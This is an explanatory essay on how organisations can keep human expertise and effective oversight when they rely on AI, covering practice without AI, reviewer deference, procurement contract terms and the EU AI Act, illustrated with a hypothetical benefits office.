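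The comparison with the group without AI is also weaker than it looks. Those participants had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so they were searching a smaller and perhaps simpler program.

Some people with unrestricted AI made sure they understood the code even though no rule required it. The six who repaired the fault had asked the AI an average of 4.2 questions about how its code worked, while the other twenty averaged 0.4. Shen and Tamkin saw the same pattern. In both studies, the people who asked may have been keener from the start. The rule is useful because it also applies to people who wouldn't have asked.

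The experiment doesn't show that compulsory explanations preserve skill, because it tested participants on their own programs immediately after they built them. The participants were beginners, and Sankaranarayanan accepts that the rule might only get in the way of experienced programmers. Even among the beginners, 72% initially found it annoying. The explanations will also take up a larger share of the time as AI gets faster. They added about 16 minutes to a job that took 48 minutes with AI, but if a newer model could do that job in five minutes, most of the time would go on explaining it.

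The benefits office could use a similar rule for refusals. Before confirming a refusal, a caseworker would have to write down which fact in the file disqualifies the claimant, and citing a score of 22 would not be enough. To refuse the ice-cream seller, for example, the caseworker would have to write that she earns too much and over which months.

### Giving juniors the cases they need

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that the software that divides tasks between people and AI should track each junior's progress and assign them tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. The AI could begin by supplying a template or part of the solution, and help less as the junior improves. The software would also occasionally give experienced people tasks that the AI could do faster, only to keep up their skills.

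For example, suppose a recruit correctly decides 95% of ordinary wage earners' claims, 60% of seasonal traders' claims and 20% of claims from people with income in two countries. The recruit would learn little from more wage earners' claims, and the two-country claims may be too hard to learn from without help, so the office should send the recruit seasonal traders' claims. The present system instead sends the recruit whichever claims score below 70 that morning.

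Part of this already works at Desai's hospital, where two trainees showed that they could infer from electronic health record logs which kinds of cases each junior doctor had seen. A hospital could then tell an emergency department trainee who hasn't seen a child with a dangerous complication of diabetes to look out for one, or assign the next such child to that trainee. There is no evidence yet that steering cases this way makes doctors more skilled or improves immediate decisions.

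The scheme may well make immediate decisions worse, since the recruit in the example gets four in ten seasonal claims wrong. An experienced caseworker has to check these claims before the letters go out and explain the mistakes, so the scheme needs enough experienced people to teach recruits. It also creates a detailed record of what each employee does badly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that organisations can use such monitoring for other purposes, such as performance ratings. If that happened, recruits would have a good reason to avoid the cases they most need to practise.

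### Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer

People can also practise during ordinary work if they record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Desai calls this "commit then compare". A trainee who wants the recommended antibiotic for a child with pneumonia would first have to name the likely bacteria and choose a drug. The oil company Shell similarly requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before they use AI on it.

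In theory, having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer protects the decision as well as the skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. An organisation that records both judgments can also see whether the person or the AI tends to be right when they differ.

But people can also give too much weight to their own opinion. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Someone who has just committed to an answer in writing may defend it against a better one. Judging first will probably help most where people defer to the AI too readily, and could do harm where they distrust an AI that is much better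 than they are.

Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's output also takes time, because they can't form an independent judgment without doing most of the work. Suppose a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a file alone and 12 minutes with the AI's score in view. Deciding alone and then spending two minutes comparing takes 32 minutes, which is longer than working without the AI. If the office requires this for only one file in five, chosen at random, the average is 16 minutes. The office then keeps almost four-fifths of the time it saved, and every caseworker still decides several files a week independently.

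People may resist even that. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users like a system less if it discourages them from relying on it. A busy caseworker can also type "refuse" without reading the file and then copy the score. The office would notice this only if it compared the first judgments with the right answers.

Some evidence therefore suggests that judging first improves immediate decisions, but nobody has shown that it preserves skill. It resembles how the customer-support agents seem to have learned, by trying something and quickly seeing how it turned out. One difference is that the feedback here is the AI's answer, which may be wrong, so people can pick up its mistakes.

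The radiation oncology panel that showed colleagues' past changes offers another kind of comparison, but only the staff's own reports support it.

### What the call screeners knew

De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of the Allegheny County child welfare hotline provides the most encouraging evidence about human review. Call screeners were less likely to follow a score when a software fault had made it wrong. Nobody had told them about the fault, so they must have been using other knowledge.

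They had heard the call, which the score didn't take into account, and they knew how to interpret it. Many had probably learned the work without the scores, because the county had introduced them only in 2016.

The screeners' knowledge of the case and task skill were enough to correct individual decisions without understanding the system. But they weren't enough to correct the software, which kept producing wrong scores until the county discovered the fault. The county might have found it sooner if someone had collected the screeners' disagreements with the scores and looked for a pattern.

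The study describes an early period with a simple tool. It shows that people can improve on a faulty system's recommendations, but it did not test whether reviewing the scores maintained their skill. Screeners who have never worked without a score might do worse today, even with the same information.

This suggests that the benefits office could take the fairly cheap step of making sure reviewers have information the model lacks. Caseworkers who still phone claimants will hear about the ice-cream van and the empty months after September. If they see only the data that went into the score, they have little to check it against.

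### Why reviewers defer, and what it costs to keep them alert

Other reviewers have done much worse. Sankaranarayanan describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at BCG. Consultants with AI produced better work, faster, on tasks that the AI could do well, but on tasks that it could not, they were correct 19 percentage points less often than consultants without it. The consultants could not reliably tell in advance which kind of task they were facing.

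These people were highly skilled, so skill alone evidently doesn't prevent deference. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also missed most of the faults in a coding agent's work. The British Society of Echocardiography, whose members examine hearts with ultrasound, warns in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* that errors become more likely if nobody requires the operator to stay involved.

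An organisation could pay people to be careful, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Singh and colleagues, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm may even prefer a less reliable AI.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that checking a claim takes effort that a caseworker values at £1, and that checking catches 80% of the AI's errors. The manager can see whether a decision turns out to be right but not whether the caseworker checked it, so pays a bonus for each right decision.

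If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises the chance of a right decision from 90% to 98%. The caseworker will check only if 8% of the bonus is worth at least £1, so the bonus has to be £12.50. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, checking adds only 0.8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be £125. The manager pays it almost every time, because almost every decision is right, and mostly for decisions that would have been right without checking. Keeping the caseworker alert therefore costs about ten times as much, although checking prevents only a tenth as many errors.

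Few offices pay this way, and many people check carefully out of professional pride or concern for the claimant. But a caseworker who has checked 200 claims in a row and found no errors will still struggle to see the point of checking the next one carefully. The calculation also assumes that the manager can observe only the final decision. A manager can avoid much of the problem by rewarding people for catching errors the office has planted, because the office decides how common those errors are, however good the AI becomes.

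An organisation can at least stop rewarding careless review of AI output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing reviewers' volume targets and making sure they don't personally benefit from approving the output. The advice is sensible, but like the paradox itself, it rests on reasoning about incentives. There is no evidence that either measure preserves skill or improves decisions.

### When practice makes today's service worse

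The main objection to this practice is that it uses real people's cases. If the AI does the job better than the employee, a patient or claimant whose case comes up in an AI-free session gets worse service. They don't benefit from the skill that the session preserves, and they probably haven't agreed to be part of it.

The Norwegian colonoscopy study suggests how much patients could lose when doctors practise without AI. If the patients examined with and without AI were similar, switching it off for 100 of the novices' patients would leave about eight with a polyp that the doctor would otherwise have found. The experienced doctors had not measurably benefited from the AI, so their patients would lose little. AI-free practice therefore does more harm to patients when novices use it to acquire a skill than when experts use it to keep one.

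Some skills aren't worth even a little effort to maintain. "I no longer know how to read a map, and that's fine," Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Association of American Medical Colleges.

People can practise the skills that an organisation does need in settings where mistakes can't hurt anyone. Pilots use simulators, and caseworkers at the benefits office could practise cheaply on closed files. Old appeals are especially useful because a tribunal has already worked out the right answer. Caseworkers also need to ask claimants the right questions, which they can't practise on a closed file. An AI could play the claimant, much as Desai described using AI to let doctors rehearse difficult conversations with patients. None of these studies tested whether skill gained this way carries over to real cases.

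People can also practise on real cases where a mistake would be small or easy to reverse. This protects the public, but it may exercise the wrong skill, since an organisation mostly needs its human fallback for serious, difficult cases. It also conflicts with good advice from Tomašev and colleagues, who want people to put more effort into checking important or uncertain cases and let the AI handle the rest smoothly. An office that followed both recommendations would have its staff review important or uncertain cases with the AI and practise without it on low-stakes ones.

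A second reading avoids much of this conflict. The caseworker decides a hard case alone, and the decision is then checked against the AI's answer or an experienced colleague's opinion before it goes out. The claimant still benefits from the AI, and the main drawback for the office is the extra staff time. This is simple with a paper file. Unless the software delays its marks, it is harder in a colonoscopy, because the doctor has to find the growth while the camera is inside the patient.

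In the benefits office, a recruit could read the ice-cream seller's file before seeing the score, notice that a summer's takings are not a year's income, and decide to pay her. The recruit would then see the score of 22. An experienced colleague could settle the disagreement before any letter went out, and the recruit would learn something about seasonal traders. The office would also have a written example of the model's mistake to send to the software firm, though the firm might not be obliged to act on it.

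## Keeping expertise through procurement contracts and law

The office's purchase contract determines whether the software firm has to act on the recruit's example. If the contract doesn't cover errors, the firm can charge for the repair, postpone it or refuse, so the staff may know exactly what is wrong with the model and still be unable to change it.

A contract can oblige the firm that supplies an AI system to share information and correct faults, but it can't give caseworkers the practice they need to maintain their skills. The law can oblige the office that uses the system to appoint people who are competent to supervise it.

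### How buying a system can set policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that American public bodies buy machine learning systems much as they buy other goods, even though these systems involve policy choices. The vendor makes these choices if the buyer doesn't, including what the model predicts, which data it learns from, and whether it is worse to accuse an innocent person or miss a guilty one.

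One of their examples comes from food stamps, the American programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. In 2002 the Department of Agriculture barred several grocers who served mainly Muslim East African families, because a system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars as signs of fraud. A reporter found innocent explanations. Women without cars shopped together, families might spend $150 on a whole goat to freeze, and customers ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that using one model of normal shopping for everybody was a policy decision. The shopkeepers could have told the designers why that model was wrong for their customers.

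Sometimes nobody outside the vendor knows what the vendor chose. Wisconsin judges used a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, and a defendant named Loomis challenged it. The courts could not establish how the score took gender into account. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, conceded that using gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question. But he advised the Court not to take the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS used gender, so the vendor's secrecy helped keep its choice from being reviewed.

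Public purchasing law does little to keep expertise in an organisation, because it protects fair bidding and value for money, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. Federal law also exempts contracts from the public consultation that new policies often require. In the benefits office, the software firm's engineers chose to treat three months' income as a year's, and the office may not have known that there was a choice to make. A manager who gave caseworkers the same instruction would probably have had to defend it.

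Governments sometimes play a role in setting such policies. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, for example, did its own research for a risk tool and commissioned an outside evaluation. Mulligan and Bamberger describe exceptions like this one in their own article, so their claim that governments play no role is somewhat too strong.

### Who can assess what a public body buys

The exceptions seem to have been rare. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, which runs the child welfare hotline, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would judge its success.

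Some agencies withheld information because they considered it a trade secret, so an unanswered request doesn't prove that nobody at the agency understood the system. But in most cases the agencies' own documents showed that they had no access to the algorithm or the model's design.

More recent research on American local governments, described in Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, found that they acquire some AI without the usual call for bids, so a review that takes place only during bidding will miss it. The benefits office might, for instance, get a new scoring feature in an update to software it already owns. The researchers also ask who in a government has both the capacity and the leverage to manage the risks. An IT analyst may see that a model is unsuitable but have no power to stop the purchase, and the manager who signs the contract may not know enough to object.

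### Contract terms and the steps they protect

A public body can use its buying power to keep some of this knowledge. In a 2021 article reviewed on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, Coglianese and Lampmann discuss using government contracts to make algorithms accountable.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the president, has since published a detailed list of contract terms in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also called M-25-22. The terms apply to contracts that agencies have put out to bid since about the end of September 2025, and to older ones that they renew or extend. Intelligence agencies, national security systems and common products that include some AI, such as word processors, are exempt.

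The table shows which of the four steps to correcting an error each term mainly protects, and how firmly OMB asks for it.

| Contract term | Step it mainly protects | OMB's position |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Showing the error | Encouraged; agencies must tell vendors what they will need for high-impact uses |
| Access for testing | Noticing and showing the error | Required |
| Rights to data and logs | Noticing and showing the error | Terms on data rights required; logs not singled out |
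| Notice of model updates | Noticing the error | Agencies should consider it |
| Staff training and handover | Noticing the error and changing the system | Handover listed as a protection against dependence on one vendor |
| Portability | Changing the system | Listed as a protection against dependence on one vendor |
| Exit | Changing the system | Agencies should plan for it |

Documentation is useful only if it is specific. An advice worker could show what was wrong with the ice-cream seller's score of 22 if they knew that the model treats the last three months' income as typical of the year, but a general description of machine learning would not help.

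OMB tells agencies to test systems on their own data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the model to pass the test. The benefits office would also need a copy of the system in which staff can change one fact and see how that affects the score. OMB says contracts must not stop an agency from sharing the vendor's test results internally, but a claimant might still have to sue to see them.

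The logs should record the data the model received about each claim, the model version, the score and the caseworker's decision. Without the version number, the office may be unable to reproduce an old score. The office also needs to own these records, because every later test of whether staff corrected the system's mistakes will rely on them.

An update can introduce unexpected errors. Suppose a new version raises overall accuracy from 92% to 94%, but accuracy for seasonal traders, who make 5% of claims, falls from 80% to 60%. The vendor could truthfully announce an improvement. If the office has notice of the update, it can first run both versions on the same old files. A random sample of 500 files would contain only about 25 from seasonal traders, so the office should add more. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to restore the previous version if a new one falls below the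 agreed standard.

Vendors can easily promise training and handover, but it is hard to verify that they have delivered them. The office could hold back the last payment until two of its own staff have found and repaired a planted fault in a test copy without the vendor's help. A switch-off drill a year later would show whether they can still do this.

Portability means the office can take its data, and ideally the trained model, to another supplier in a usable form. OMB's suggested protections include rights to code and models the vendor produces under the contract. These rights are of little use if nobody at the office or the new supplier knows how to run the model.

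None of the seven terms requires the firm to respond to reported faults. The office therefore needs an eighth term that sets separate deadlines for answering a report and correcting the fault, and requires the firm to help find other claimants with the same problem. OMB encourages agencies to make vendors correct unacceptable behaviour, and suggests terms for collecting feedback from users.

A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers the agency's own duty to listen. According to the National Law Review, agencies using high-impact AI must train people to oversee it, offer remedies or appeals to those affected, and stop using AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. High-impact AI is AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to housing and jobs. Agencies can grant waivers if they publicly report and justify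 them. A claimant could win an appeal under these rules without any change to the model, so the agency needs the contract terms too.

M-25-22 was apparently still current in May 2026, when the OECD added *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026) to its database of AI policies.

M-25-22 is meant to prevent agencies from depending on a single vendor, but it includes no instruction to keep people who can do the work without AI. An agency could follow every term and change suppliers smoothly, yet still lose its last caseworker who can decide a difficult case unaided.

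### Why removing a system does not restore the skill

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that much of an AI system's effect remains after the system is withdrawn. It calls what remains "AI debris", and uses "capability debris" for the part that is lost human judgment and expertise. An organisation with a good exit clause may therefore be unable to go back to its old way of working, because switching off the software doesn't give anyone practice, bring back staff who have left or teach recruits what they never learned.

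Old scores and habits left behind by an AI system can also make it harder for staff to recover their expertise. If the benefits office dropped its system, the old scores would still be in its files, and a caseworker might treat a past score of 22 as a fact about the claimant. The office might also keep asking every self-employed person for extra documents because the model used to give them low scores. Staff would then repeat some of the model's mistakes as they practised working without it.

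Frimpong's own examples don't show lost skill. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down women, but, as Frimpong acknowledges, no public evidence shows how the tool affected recruiters' later judgment. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and by 2021 they had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims. This is strong evidence that harm to families can outlast a system, but it doesn't show whether officials lost skill. The case for capability debris rests on earlier work, including Bainbridge's and the study of the accounting firm. The loss isn't inevitable, since the experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after AI as before it.

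An exit clause should give more notice when people relearn more slowly. Suppose caseworkers have lost half their skill and go back to deciding every file by hand on the day the office gives notice. If they regain half of the missing skill every three months, they will be at about 88% of their old level after six months. If regaining half takes 2.3 years, as in Caosun and Aral's example, they will be at only 57% after six months.

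If the system had been paying 60% of claims automatically, the same thirty caseworkers would also have two and a half times as many files to handle. The office would therefore need to phase the system out while they retrained, and the contract would have to guarantee access to it at a known price until they had finished. The office's own tests of how caseworkers perform without the system are the best guide to how long that would take.

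Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. It includes preserving records of the system's decisions, repairing harm, keeping a way to contest old decisions and naming who remains responsible. Frimpong expects organisations to adopt the checklist mainly if procurement rules or regulators require it.

### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union put some of these protections into law in its AI Act, but has recently delayed most of them and weakened one. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Act calls the supplier of a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

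The dates below apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who gets public benefits and choosing job applicants. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 start on 2 August 2028.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
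| 13 | Providers supply clear instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Providers design systems so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployers appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect before December 2027 |

#### The weaker literacy duty

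The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new versions of Article 4. The old version required organisations to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The new version requires them to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and specifies that they need not guarantee any individual a specific level. The stated reason for the change is that the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

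The old duty was not strict, since "to their best extent" left plenty of leeway. But an office whose staff had all failed an AI literacy test would have struggled to argue that their literacy was sufficient. Under the new wording, the office can cite the course they attended as evidence that it complied.

Neither version protects staff's skill at the task itself. The Act defines AI literacy as the knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. The benefits office could teach AI literacy well and still have nobody left who can decide a claim without a score.

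#### Instructions, oversight and deployers' duties

*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) comes closer to the documentation a buyer would want. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* (RGPD) requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect unexpected behaviour and stay aware of automation bias.

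The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the office, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. It doesn't specify whether competence includes being able to decide a claim without the system. But if the office has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. If no staff could decide claims without the system, suspending it would leave claimants without decisions, so this duty gives the office an indirect reason to maintain that expertise.

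Deployers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short. If the office refuses the ice-cream seller in September and a tribunal hears her appeal in May, the log could already be gone. A contract can require longer storage and give the office control of logs that would otherwise stay with the firm.

The Omnibus also made changes that could help people find and correct errors. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises the market.

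If an office substantially modifies a high-risk system, the Act can treat it as the new provider. The original firm must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. The Omnibus specifies these obligations and adds fines for breaking them. An office with good engineers could use this information and access to correct a model its supplier won't change, but it would also take on a provider's legal duties, which few benefits offices could manage.

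#### A right to an explanation with few systems to apply it to

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Omnibus left this article's date unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 are also exempt from the Act's high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no final date. The ice-cream seller might therefore wait until 2030 for a right that is formally in force now. The exemption also gives companies a small reason not to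 redesign faulty old systems.

Even then, the office could give her an unhelpful answer, such as that the score was one factor and her income was too high, without saying how the model had estimated that income. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The office can give such an explanation only if it has the information, so her right depends partly on the contract.

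Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and EU data protection law already gives people a similar right for some automated decisions. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit Article 86's practical effect.

### Whether the rules produce expertise or paperwork

The Act's high-risk duties can't yet have preserved anyone's expertise, because they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests one way they could fail. It reports that teams asked to prove they have competent human oversight point to an organisation chart, which shows who is responsible but not whether that person could recognise a wrong score. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how common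 the problem is.

The accounting firm is a better-documented warning. It never tested whether its training worked, and it could have shown a regulator a good training record while its staff were forgetting how to do the work.

The six-month limit for American pilots who fly by instruments comes closer to protecting the skill itself. A comparable rule for the benefits office would require anyone who oversees the scores to have decided a certain number of files that year without using the scores. Neither the AI Act nor M-25-22 requires this.

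Regulators could instead ask for results, such as how many seeded errors the reviewers caught and how long the office took to correct the model after a complaint. An office could improve these figures by planting easy errors, so the regulator would need to inspect a sample of the errors. The regulator would therefore need staff who can recognise a hard benefits claim.

### Trade secrets, cost and the case for shared experts

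Vendors have a reasonable case for some secrecy. A firm that has spent years on a model loses its advantage if a competitor can read the code, and people might evade a fraud detector if they knew exactly what it checked for. According to EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, some of the AI Act's duties to share information along the supply chain don't override the protection of trade secrets. The judge in the Houston case also accepted that the vendor could keep its method secret.

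But a buyer can learn a lot without seeing the code. With a test copy, the office can find the error in seasonal traders' scores while the firm's method stays confidential. If that isn't enough, an independent expert can inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses both, the office would be making decisions it cannot defend, and it should probably buy something else. The office should ask before signing, because the vendor has more reason to agree while it is still trying to make the sale.

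Cost is a more serious objection. Vendors will charge for the time spent on testing, documentation and handover, and small firms may decide not to bid. Delay also does harm if the new system would be better than the old process. When the White House (2025) announced the two memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement for the government's slow adoption of AI. A full set of terms makes little sense for software that sorts the office's incoming post, provided that it cannot lose a claim, but is easier to justify for a system whose decisions affect whether people can pay their rent.

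Public bodies could spend less time assessing the systems they buy by sharing experts. Suppose twenty benefits offices buy the same system and a thorough assessment takes 60 working days. Twenty separate assessments would take 1,200 days. If one team did the main assessment and each office spent five days on local checks, the total would be 160.

The local checks matter because a model that works in one place may fail in another. A report had told Wisconsin to check COMPAS on its own population, but the state used the scores before doing so. Researchers advising California on COMPAS found it unclear whether formulas developed on New York probationers would work for California's prisoners and parolees.

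Mulligan and Bamberger therefore favour a central pool of experts and guidance that agencies can reuse. Their models were the US Digital Service and 18F, two teams created under President Obama that lent engineers and designers to federal agencies. Such teams can disappear quickly, though. The Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency in January 2025 and closed 18F that March. An office that had relied on either would have lost its technical advice without any change to its own staff or contracts.

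Experts also need access and authority. New York City appointed a task force in 2018 to examine its automated decision systems. In April 2019, two people testified to the city council that the city had not yet identified any of these systems to the task force.

The American organ transplant network has a more durable arrangement. Committees of experts, including transplant doctors, develop the rules for allocating organs, and the network publishes each factor and its weight. It helps that everyone recognised from the start that setting these rules meant making medical and political choices. A benefits office that buys a scoring system to save time may not realise that it is making policy choices too.

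The office will need its own experts even with a good central team. A visiting engineer could discover that the score depends on the last three months of income, but might see nothing wrong with that until a caseworker explained how seasonal workers, such as ice cream sellers, get by in winter.
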